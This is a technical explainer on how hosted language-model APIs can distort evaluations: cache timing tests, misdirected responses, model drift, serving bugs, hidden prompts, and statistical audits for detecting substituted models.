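The test compared timings for two kinds of request. For the first, one user sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters between one and 25 times, and then a second user sent a prompt that shared its first 95%. For the second, a user sent a new random prompt that the server could not have seen before. The test collected 250 timings of each kind, in random order. Without a shared cache, both sets of timings should follow the same distribution.

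To compare the sets, Gu and colleagues used a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_t\,\left[F_{\text{repeated}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)\right]$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of responses that start within time $t$. With 250 timings in each set, the probability of a gap of at least $D$ under the null hypothesis is roughly $e^{-250D^2}$. Gu and colleagues required a probability below $10^{-8}$, which takes a gap of about 27 percentage points. For example, 60% of responses to repeated openings might start within 0.4 seconds, compared with 33% of responses to new ones. This strict threshold makes false alarms very unlikely, even across dozens of tests.

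They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only because of an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within an organisation, as both companies had documented.

The negative results are less certain. DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens read from its cache, so the cache was working, yet the timings showed no significant difference. Some of the other providers that passed the test may also have had caches that the test did not detect.

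In October 2024, Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings. At least five then made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the embedding model.

### Gateways can undo the separation

A gateway such as OpenRouter normally sends its customers' requests to a provider under the gateway's own account, so the provider sees thousands of unrelated people as one organisation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether these customers also share a cache, using one model from each of three providers in November and December 2025. The table shows whether a prompt from one account turned up in another account's cache.

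| Provider | Called directly | Through OpenRouter's account | Through OpenRouter with the user's own provider key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No | Yes, in 100% of requests | No |
| Fireworks | No | Yes, judging by timing | No |
| OpenAI | No | In 4.8% of requests | No |

Fireworks was one of the seven providers that shared a cache among all customers in 2024, so the direct test suggests that it has since separated customers' caches. OpenAI's 4.8% is 12 of 250 requests, far below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for detection. Those 12 are still hard to dismiss, because two random prompts would practically never share an opening of thousands of letters by accident. Fahey sent OpenRouter a draft of the paper in December 2025, and OpenRouter may have changed its practice since.

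A shared cache might worry a researcher who wants to keep test questions secret, because it could let someone confirm that a question they already have is in use. Fahey writes that Gu and colleagues also showed that reconstructing unknown prompts is feasible, but Gu and colleagues report that they could not do this in practice.

### What a shared cache does to an evaluation

A shared cache does not change the content of a prompt. In the models behind chat services, the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. So when a researcher's prompt opens with the same text as another customer's, the stored results for that opening are the same ones the model would have computed for the researcher, and they include nothing from the rest of the other customer's prompt. At most, the last digits differ, as they also do when other customers' traffic changes the batch size.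 Gu and colleagues saw differences of around 0.0001 or less in the numbers from OpenAI's embedding model.

Some systems use a different kind of cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. That would change what a researcher measures, because two versions of a question could get the same answer without the model processing the second. Gu and colleagues didn't test for this kind of cache.

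Ordinary prompt caches distort measurements of speed. In Fahey's test of Fireworks through OpenRouter, responses started after an average of 0.43 seconds with a new prompt and 0.39 seconds when another account had already sent the same opening. Suppose a test program puts the same long instructions before each of 500 questions. If model A's provider caches them and model B's doesn't, A will look faster for a reason unrelated to the model. Through a gateway, even A's first request may be fast if another team ran the same public benchmark a few minutes earlier.

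Caching also changes costs. Fahey notes that OpenAI charged 90% less for cached input with its GPT-5 models. If the instructions take up 4,000 tokens and each question 200, caching the instructions cuts the input cost of a request to one seventh. A study that reports the price per question should therefore state how much of the input was cached.

Timings are noisy for other reasons too. When Fahey called Groq directly, prompts with a cached opening took longer on average (0.77 seconds) than new ones (0.46 seconds), although the token counts showed that the cache was working. A researcher who wants to measure speed without a cache can start every prompt with a different random string, preferably in a separate run, since the string might affect the answers. Alternating between the two conditions being compared also helps, because a busy period then slows both.

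### Confirmed cases of misdirected text

In the best-known case, on 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats, though not model answers. OpenAI explained that its servers cached user information and reused a pool of connections to the cache. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually this caused an error, but if the leftover data was of the type the next request expected, it looked valid.

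A fault in ChatGPT may have shown users the first message of other people's new chats and exposed the billing details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour period. OpenAI's account doesn't mention swapped answers, so there is no reason to think the fault changed any test results from that day.

In 2025, a fault in Google's Vertex AI service sent some responses to the wrong requests. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), some intermediate servers mishandled requests that contained a particular header, and a connection could then return the response to one request in answer to a later one. The fault affected only streaming requests, in which the text arrives piece by piece. It affected Claude, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and OpenAI's open models, but not Google's own Gemini models. Someone comparing Gemini with Claude on Vertex AI that summer would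 therefore have risked getting swapped responses only for Claude.

One of the customers was GitHub, whose coding assistant, Copilot, got some of its Claude answers through Google. In a notice to affected users, which one of them posted on Hacker News in November 2025, GitHub estimated that about 0.00092% (roughly one in 109,000) of the Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 responses that came through Google between 10 August and 23 September were misdirected. The problem had been going on for six weeks when GitHub learned of it from several users who reported answers unrelated to their prompts. GitHub could identify the users whose answers had gone to someone else, but not who had received them, because it doesn't keep the responses.

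GitHub switched off the connection to Google within two hours of learning about the problem, which left it short of capacity. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2025), the public status entry for that night, reports that 0.46% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests and 7.83% of Sonnet 3.7 requests failed over about nine hours. A researcher testing Sonnet 4 through Copilot that night would have been 500 times more likely to have a request fail because of the shutoff than to receive another user's answer because of the original fault.

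### Reports that nobody has confirmed

On 5 June 2026, several Claude models returned errors for about three hours. cside's *AI API security* (2026) describes users' reports that some API calls returned answers to other people's prompts. In one widely shared report, one user's task appeared in another user's response. cside, which sells browser security software, relied on screenshots and first-hand accounts, and notes that Anthropic had not confirmed any exposure.

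Anthropic logged the incident only as elevated errors, and its updates, which IsDown's *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026) reproduces, discuss only success rates. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026), the final report dates the problem from 15:08 to 18:27 UTC and doesn't mention exposed customer data. The lack of any mention is weak evidence that no answers were swapped, because GitHub's status entry for the confirmed case also mentioned only degraded availability. Researchers who collected answers from Opus 4.5 to 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6 during that period should probably collect them again even if none were swapped, because of the errors.

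In *API returning internal debug/test responses instead of actual content* (2026), a developer reports that Gemini's API returned what looked like the output of a connection test more than 50 times between 29 January and 3 February. The text named Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although the developer had requested two other models. A model is unlikely to have invented the same odd format that many times, but the post doesn't rule out a connection test in the developer's own software as the source.

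*generateContent with responseSchema returns content from a different, unrelated prior request*, a much more thorough report from July 2026, describes two requests to Gemini for profiles of the same preferred share. The developer sent them nearly two hours apart and supplied fresh research each time. Twenty of the 24 fields in the second profile were identical to the first, including the share price of $14.23, although the second run's research gave $14.26. The developer found none of the old figures in the second outgoing request. The two responses had different identifiers and token counts, so the API had not sent the same reply twice.

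If those logs are complete, chance can't explain the result, and something between the developer and the model must have kept the earlier text. No other customer's data appeared, so this would not be a leak between users, but it could damage an evaluation more than a leak would. A researcher who asks each question five times to see how much the answers vary would overestimate the model's consistency if some of the answers were copies. Google had not confirmed a fault, and the developer could not identify a mechanism.

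### Invented text can look like someone else's

In May 2025 a developer reported to OpenAI that its transcription model was returning other people's chats. The developer had sent audio recordings close to the limit of 1,500 seconds and got back fluent text in various languages on subjects unrelated to the audio. One response was a detailed financial report on an obscure company in Kazakhstan. When the developer asked ChatGPT for the same report with web search off, it replied that it had no figures for the company. The developer took this as proof that the report came from a real user's session.

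OpenAI gave a different explanation in July. Audio above a certain length was cut down to an empty query, so the model started from a random token and continued from it. The result reads like part of a real conversation because the model was trained on similar text. The developer then rechecked the financial report, found that most of its figures were suspiciously round and didn't match public records, and withdrew the claim.

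Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, have also reported apparent leaks. In *Cross-session content leakage*, a Windows user asked about a serial port in spring 2026 and got Mac file paths and error logs from an unfamiliar project. Cursor's staff traced the request, found only one user's session on the server and concluded that the model had made the content up. The paths all led to "file not found" errors, but this doesn't show that they were invented, as the staff argued, because a real path from a stranger's computer would fail on this user's computer too.

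The trace is better evidence, but its strength depends on which systems it covered. In the Copilot case, the answers were swapped at Google, so a search of GitHub's own servers for mixed-up sessions would have found nothing. Cursor's staff also said that other users had seen the same behaviour with the model that handled the request, which suggests that the model was the cause. They conceded that a hallucination and a real leak look the same to the user.

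Staff gave the same explanation for *Foreign code in agent response*, in which an answer about one web framework turned into a tutorial on another halfway through. In July 2026, they also gave it to canardleteer in *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*. The explanation is plausible in both cases, because a single odd token can make a model change subject and generic tutorials are common in training data. But a mixed-up stream could also change subject in the middle of an answer, so the text alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

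Even while a fault is active, an off-topic answer is more likely to be the model's own error than a misdirected answer if the model's errors are the more frequent of the two. If a model goes off topic in one answer out of 10,000, then at GitHub's rate of one misdirected answer in 109,000, only about 8% of the off-topic answers would be answers to another user's request. The proportion would be higher for a model that rarely goes off topic.

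### How large is the threat?

At GitHub's rate, a study with 500 questions has about a 0.5% chance of containing any misdirected answers. It would take ten to move model B's score by two percentage points, which would require a rate more than 2,000 times higher. Misdirected answers are therefore a very unlikely explanation for the gap between A and B.

But GitHub's figure is an average over six weeks for one customer. The fault in Google's system depended on a header that only some programs send, so other customers may have had higher or lower rates. Google has not published an overall figure. If the swaps came in bursts, a few studies could have received several.

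An answer meant for another user usually looks like a wrong answer, so it lowers the score slightly. The exception is a multiple-choice test where the stray answer is also a single letter. With four options, it would be right about a quarter of the time.

The threat is more serious for studies of rare events. At GitHub's rate, a safety study that collects 100,000 answers could expect about one stray answer. If one answer contains a real person's details, the researcher might conclude that the model memorised them from its training data, when they actually came from another customer's prompt. For the same reason, a single transcript isn't enough to support a claim that a model did something bizarre on its own.

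Agents are also more vulnerable to stray responses, because a single one can affect every later step. Cursor's agent used the user's computer to run some of the commands in the foreign text. In an evaluation, running such commands could ruin the rest of the run, whether the model invented them or they came from someone else.

### Checking that an answer belongs to its question

The developer who reported the repeated Gemini profiles now automatically checks that a sample of the figures in each request appears in the answer. This works well for tasks such as summarising a document, where a good answer has to repeat specific details.

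For other open-ended questions, a researcher can compare each answer with all 500 questions, for example by counting the unusual words they share. An answer should normally match its own question best, and an answer unrelated to that question has only about a one in 500 chance of doing so. The researcher can then read the answers that match another question better, most of which will probably be harmless. If an answer does fit a different question from the same test, the most likely cause is the researcher's own script, especially if it sends many requests at once and pairs the replies with the questions afterwards.

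Short answers need another method, because a stray "B" looks like any other "B". The script can add a random six-letter code to each question, with an instruction to repeat the code after the answer. There are 309 million possible codes, so if the model returns the code from another question, and the two requests shared no history, something has mixed them up. A missing code is weaker evidence, because it may mean that the model didn't follow the instruction. The extra instruction could affect the answers, so the researcher should use the same one for every model or add it to only a sample of the questions.

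When the check flags an answer, the saved record should include the full text, the time, the request identifier and the token counts. An input count far below the expected length would suggest that the question never reached the model, as with the long audio recordings. It also helps to ask the question again. If the answers keep going off topic, the problem is probably in the model or the prompt. A normal second answer does little to distinguish a leak from a rare invention, since neither would be expected to recur. The most direct way to find out is for the provider to look up the request identifier in its logs.

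Researchers should decide how to score flagged answers before they see the results, and use the same rule for both models. Dropping all of them would inflate the score of a model that really does give off-topic answers. It is safer to count them as wrong in the main score, unless the provider confirms a fault, and to report a second score without them. If B gets 400 of the 500 questions right and gives three off-topic answers, the two scores are 80.0% and 80.5%.

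## Is the same model still answering, and how can an outsider tell?

Misdirected answers are rare, but changes to the service behind a model's name are not. Four kinds of change can be hard to tell apart from outside:

| Change | Who makes it | Requests affected | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to a newer version | The developer | Usually all, from a certain date | A new model name in the response |
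| A fault appears in the serving software | Whoever runs the servers | Often only a share | Strange characters, or nothing visible |
| A host uses a compressed or cheaper model | The host | All or a share | Answers that differ from a reference copy's |
| Someone adds text before the user's message | The provider or a gateway | Usually all | More input tokens than the researcher sent |

If a provider discloses that another model answered, a script can record it, but the researcher may have to infer the changes listed in the table from the answers.

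### New versions under an old name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models were asked to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A comparison of the two models would therefore have put GPT-4 34 points ahead in March and 25 points behind in June. A script that used an alias instead of naming a snapshot would have switched versions whenever OpenAI moved the alias.

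GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June because the June version skipped the reasoning and gave only the answer. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. So most of the drop came from the June version no longer following the instruction to reason.

The first version of the study used only primes, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected, in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test made up entirely of primes, that change looks like a collapse in ability. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability, though users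 needed slightly different prompts to bring it out.

The revised study includes 500 composite numbers, and its results support the critique of the June version, which called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. The March version's score of 84% isn't enough to rebut the critique, even though a model that always guessed "prime" would score only 50%. The composites were random numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that calls these composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. The March version may have worked through the divisions, and its reasoning was mostly sound in the eight answers that Chen and colleagues inspected, but the score alone doesn't show this. Composites without small factors would have made a better test.

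Chen and colleagues also asked how many "happy numbers", which are defined by repeatedly adding up squared digits, lie in a short interval. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the June version again gave a bare answer. This is consistent with a change in the model's habits, but a researcher who reuses an old prompt will see a different score whether the habits or the ability changed. Only a second prompt can show whether the model still has the ability.

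### Graders change too

A result can also drift when the tested model stays the same, because the grader is often a hosted model. Many studies measured how toxic a model's text is with Perspective API, a hosted service that rates comments from 0 to 1. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent it a well-known set of prompts that the set's creators had scored before September 2020. The texts were identical, but the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper calls this a 49% reduction, though the counts give 46%.)

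A change in the grader matters when researchers copy old scores into new comparisons. HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 models, scored the toxicity of each model's answers when it added the model. When HELM had been running for about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers, and 13 models had different results and 24 had different ranks. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its measured share of toxic answers fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had such similar scores that a small change in the grader was enough to reorder them.

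The service's maintainers had warned that scores might change without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model joins the comparison. If the control scores have changed, the old results need rescoring too.

That remedy works only while the grader exists. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, so once it closes, no grader will be able to reproduce many published scores.

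### Faults in the serving software

In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file never changes and that every server runs exactly the same software, adding, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). In 2025, drift did occur in the serving software.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

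| Fault | Active in 2025 | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router sent requests to servers meant for a longer context window | From 5 August; fix began 4 September and reached all platforms by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% at the peak on 31 August |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted some output | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4; Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August | None reported |
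| The token-selection routine sometimes dropped the best token | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | None reported |

The routing fault became much worse on 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic sent more traffic to the wrong servers. It was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

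The corrupted output was the easiest to notice, because Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The token-selection fault was much harder to diagnose. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to select the most likely tokens before sampling. At certain batch sizes, the method returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token. In the three-token example, losing the first token would raise the second token's probability from 24.5% to 73%. Such an error is far more serious than the usual rounding differences between batches.

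Setting the temperature to zero would not have avoided the problem. Anthropic had seen tokens dropped at that setting in December 2024 and had added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the deeper fault, and the same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next.

If a researcher had sent 500 questions to Sonnet 4 in early August, Anthropic would have misrouted about four of them, compared with about 80 at the peak. Accuracy on those 80 would have had to fall by 12.5 points to lower the overall score by two points. Anthropic did not report how much accuracy fell on misrouted questions, but its own benchmarks did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

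The faults' effects also depended on the host. On Amazon Bedrock, the routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004% of requests. The other two faults didn't affect either platform. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that commentators saw this as part of the difficulty.

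Researchers learned all this late, since Anthropic's status report on the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), first gave dates for two of the faults on 9 September. Anyone who finished collecting answers in August would have had to go back and check whether the faults had affected them.

### Text added before the question

A single sentence in a hidden system prompt can lower a model's score. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited how many words the model could write between steps and at the end. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations later included one on which Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both did 3% worse, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The change did not affect the API, so during those four days researchers who tested Claude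 through Claude Code were testing something different from those who used the API.

Billing records can reveal added text that a researcher can't see. Parikh asked models for the date through OpenRouter in a one-line message with no system prompt. GPT-4o's bill showed 12 input tokens, about what such a message should need, while Grok 4.7's showed 1,247, a difference too large to come from their tokenizers. The surplus stayed the same for every message, and from the second call on, 1,152 of the tokens came from the cache, so the added text must have been mostly or entirely identical each time. Its contents are unknown, and either xAI or OpenRouter could have added it.

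A normal token count doesn't prove that nothing was added to the prompt. GPT-5.5 and four other models gave the correct date, although their bills showed only 11 or 12 input tokens. They must have received the date without it appearing on the bill. Researchers should therefore treat any billed input tokens beyond those they sent as a lower bound on how much was added.

Researchers can sometimes remove the extra text by sending their own system prompt. One host of Kimi K2.5 billed 19 more tokens than other hosts for the same message. When Parikh sent a system prompt, the surplus fell to one token, which suggests that it replaced the host's default prompt. The surplus remained on hosts of two other models.

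### Comparing the service with a reference copy

An outsider can test for a changed model by asking whether the service and a trusted reference copy draw their answers from the same probability distribution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the null hypothesis in essentially this form:

$$H_0: P_{\text{service}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all prompts } x$$

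Here $y$ is an answer, and the alternative hypothesis is that the distributions differ for at least some prompts. Comparing individual answers wouldn't work, because two unmodified copies of a model often give different answers to the same prompt.

A two-sample test can be done by hand for a single question with one-word answers:

1. Collect answers from both sources under the same settings. Suppose the question is "Name a colour". The reference copy answers "blue" nine times and "teal" once, while the service answers "blue" four times and "teal" six times.
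2. Calculate how different the two samples are. Cai and colleagues use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

   $$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(r,r')] + E[k(s,s')] - 2E[k(r,s)]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are random answers from the reference, $s$ and $s'$ are random answers from the service, and $k$ measures how similar two answers are. For one-word answers, $k$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two draws from the reference sample match 82% of the time, two from the service sample 52%, and one from each 42%. The result is $0.82 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.42 = 0.50$.
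3. Shuffle all 20 answers together, split them into two groups of ten and recalculate the discrepancy. If both sources have the same distribution, it doesn't matter which answer came from where, so shuffled groups should often differ as much as the real ones.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a discrepancy of at least 0.50.

In this example the p-value is 5.7%, so the test narrowly fails to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, even though the samples look very different. With 20 answers from each source in the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.2%. For longer answers, $k$ counts the positions at which both texts have the same token. A test with several questions should shuffle answers only within each question.

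Cai and colleagues tried this test on models and their quantized versions, which store each weight in fewer bits and are cheaper to run. For the smaller models, the test detected the switch less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantized version. The rate was usually about 5%, which is how often a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

They also trained classifiers to tell the two versions' texts apart, with 10,000 training examples per version. Accuracy was between 49% and 52%, about chance, although similar classifiers had distinguished entirely different models about 98% of the time. Quantization at this level therefore probably has little effect on a study of everyday conversation. The result is less reassuring for a test with long chains of reasoning, which are more sensitive to small changes in the probabilities.

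Asking the model its name is even less reliable. The models that Cai and colleagues tested identified their family and developer correctly, but rarely their size or quantization. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made other models answer that they were Llama.

### Why it is hard to notice a few replaced answers

A host can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If the share is $\rho$, the answers come from a mixture:

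$$P_{\text{service}} = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{reference}} + \rho\,P_{\text{substitute}}$$

Subtracting the reference distribution from both sides gives

$$P_{\text{service}} - P_{\text{reference}} = \rho\,(P_{\text{substitute}} - P_{\text{reference}})$$

The difference between the answer distributions shrinks in proportion to $\rho$, the fraction of answers the host replaces. MMD² is a squared distance, so it shrinks in proportion to $\rho^2$. It is 100 times smaller when the host replaces 10% of the answers than when it replaces all of them.

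If a service sends 10% of 200 requests to a substitute model, only about 20 responses come from the substitute, and some of those will look just like the reference model's. Suppose the reference model returns "teal" 10% of the time and the substitute returns it 60% of the time. The service would then return "teal" about 30 times in 200, compared with about 20 for the reference model. That gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so a test at the 5% level would usually miss it. An 80% chance of detecting the substitution would require about 680 answers each from the service and the reference model.

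The effect on an evaluation can still matter. If the substitute is 20 points less accurate than model B, replacing 10% of B's answers lowers B's score by two points, which would explain the whole gap between A and B.

### Identifying a model from one-word answers

Parikh's *Forty Questions* takes a different approach and asks which of 94 known models most probably gave a set of answers. The questions have the form "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Each model answered the questions eight times, and the counts of its answers make up its profile. Let $V$ be one more than the number of different answers that all the models together gave to a question. If a given model gave an answer $n$ times out of $N$, its estimated probability is

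$$\frac{n + 0.1}{N + 0.1V}$$

The 0.1 prevents a single new answer from ruling out a model. Suppose one model answers "petrichor" six times out of eight, another never does, and $V$ is 20. The estimates are 61% and 1%, so a single "petrichor" makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second. The method multiplies these probabilities across the questions and picks the model with the highest product.

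A model's answers to 40 questions identified it correctly 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 89% to 94% across different random sets of 40 questions, so the choice of questions hardly matters when there are 40 of them. Adding the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a system prompt giving the model a made-up persona lowered it by 9 to 16.

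In October 2026 Parikh used all 96 questions to audit 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, where each endpoint is one provider's version of one model. The audit cost $7.20, and 92 endpoints matched the model their providers claimed to serve. The other four did not, and explaining such a mismatch takes much more evidence.

An endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4. Maverick ranked 91st of 94 candidate models for the endpoint. The endpoint also called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, while two other Maverick hosts always named Llama. It billed three test messages as 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, exactly matching the counts from Gemma 4 hosts. Together, these results are very strong evidence that the endpoint was serving Gemma 4. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts. Within a week of Parikh's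 report, the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter.

Researchers who let OpenRouter choose the provider could have received answers from the Gemma endpoint without knowing. On the day of the audit, four of ten Maverick requests sent without a fixed provider returned token counts that matched that endpoint's. Ten requests are too few to estimate how often OpenRouter usually chooses it, but they show why a study should fix the provider.

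The mismatched Kimi K2.5 endpoint was probably serving the right model with reasoning turned off. When Parikh turned reasoning off at other hosts, their answers also looked like those of the older Kimi K2. In one of two unresolved cases, the model that Mistral's own API labeled Mistral Small 3.2 resembled a newer Mistral model in two of three runs. Mistral may have been serving a newer release under an old name, but 12 tokens of added text could also explain the resemblance.

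Two endpoints can both match the claimed model and still behave differently. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model and found significant differences at 22, of which 18 still matched the claimed model. Some of the variation came from reasoning. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on nearly every call, three never did, and one did so on 38% of calls. An older audit that Parikh cites found that 11 of 31 Llama endpoints had different output distributions from Meta's published weights. The two audits are compatible, because a change much too small to make one model look like another can still shift its output distribution.

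### Honest hosts that fail the test

A two-sample test can correctly find a difference and still mislead the researcher about its cause. If the host uses a temperature of 0.7 and the reference copy runs at 1, their output distributions differ even with identical weights. A default system prompt has the same effect. According to Parikh's summary of Wang and colleagues' work on *AgentProv*, two such tests rejected the model 67% and 53% of the time when the host was serving the advertised model but had added a prompt. These rejections are false alarms if the researcher is testing whether the host has switched models, but not really if the researcher only wants to know whether two hosts' scores are comparable.

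Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two. Their method runs the claimed model locally and calculates how improbable each of the service's answers is under it. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. If $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that the local model implies for that position, the answer's score is

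$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

An answer that really came from the claimed model should usually score near zero. A score above 3 means the text contains many more improbable tokens than that model would normally produce.

The method first chooses the temperature at which the scores of all the answers add up to roughly zero. If an honest host uses an unusual temperature, all the scores shift in the same direction, and this adjustment largely cancels the shift. Replaced answers still stand out because they are individually improbable. The method then counts the scores above 3 and compares that count with a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated answers locally under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, including different temperatures, a default system prompt and repetition penalties.

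They collected 143,955 responses from real APIs and tested the method on 26 endpoints they classed as honest, which served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed answers from other models into the real model's output. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect the mixture.

| Claimed model and type of answer | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
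|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, up to 30 tokens | Previous release, outside host | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen, up to 400 tokens | Previous release, outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen, up to 400 tokens | Previous release, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma, up to 30 tokens | Related Gemma model | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, up to 400 tokens | Related Gemma model | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Mei and colleagues calibrated two older tests, including the MMD test, to tolerate the same ordinary configurations. With that calibration, neither test ever detected a 10% replacement on the short answers. Mei and colleagues had to adapt both tests for this comparison, but a separate check with sampling closer to the original MMD method also detected nothing.

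The rows for Qwen's previous release show that the result depends on the host. The substitute had the same name on both hosts, but the method caught it 69% of the time with one host's long answers and never with the other's. The long answers used each host's default settings, while the short answers used fixed settings and gave similar rates (33% and 42%), so the defaults are a likely reason for the difference.

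The test's false-alarm rate depends heavily on how well its calibration anticipates what hosts do. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the calibration, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short answers. Another endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, triggered an alarm in 79% of tests on short answers and 99% on long ones, although the calibration had included a different default prompt.

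The list of honest endpoints is also partly an assumption. Mei and colleagues chose them using the hosts' documentation and a short check that each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, neither of which proves that the endpoint ran the right model. A switched model would have caused a high false-alarm rate only if the method could detect the switch.

### Finding something to compare with

All these tests need a trusted reference, and the best one is a copy the researcher runs from the developer's published weights. Parikh instead built the profiles from answers obtained through OpenRouter, so some profiles included answers from the suspect endpoints. About 17% of the profile for Mistral Small 3.2 seems to have come from the endpoint that later failed to match. Parikh rebuilt the profiles from other hosts' answers, and the four mismatches remained.

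Outsiders have no copy of closed models such as GPT and Claude to run, so they can't use *API-TAIL*. They can compare two hosts of the same model, such as Anthropic's API and Amazon Bedrock. This might have revealed the faults of August 2025, since they affected Bedrock much less or not at all. But a match would show only that both hosts serve the same thing, and a difference wouldn't show which is wrong.

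Outsiders can also compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. A researcher could collect 20 answers to each of 40 questions on the first day of a study and again on the last. A second set on the first day would show the ordinary variation between runs. Across 14 models, Parikh found that a model's most common answer matched the original one on 89% of questions after weeks or months. This showed no sign of drift, since two halves of a single day's answers matched on 84%, although each half contained fewer answers.

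Such a comparison can show that a service changed between the two dates, but not that it ran the advertised model on either date. It would also miss a fault that came and went in between. Repeating a smaller test each day would help catch such faults, but chance alone will produce some alarms. A test at the 5% level, run daily for 100 days, will raise about five alarms even if nothing changes. Parikh had the same problem with 96 endpoints and corrected for it by requiring stronger evidence from each one.

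### A provider that knows the test

A dishonest provider could recognise the 96 published questions and send only those to the genuine model, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. Parikh also suggests that a provider could hide the expected answers in a system prompt or train a cheaper model to imitate them. The hidden answers might show up in the token counts, but only if the provider bills for them.

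Keeping some questions secret is a partial defence. Many questions carry similar information about a model, so new ones may work as well as the published ones, though nobody has tested this against a provider that is trying to cheat. A provider that notices signs of an audit, such as the same prompt arriving hundreds of times, can also replace fewer answers for a while.

A test that uses the study's own questions is harder to evade. *API-TAIL* needs only one answer to each ordinary prompt, so a researcher with the model's weights could apply it to the 500 scored answers. To pass, the provider would have to send the evaluation to the genuine model, and the score would be right. But if the 500 questions come from a famous benchmark, the provider may send those to the genuine model and give ordinary customers a cheaper one.

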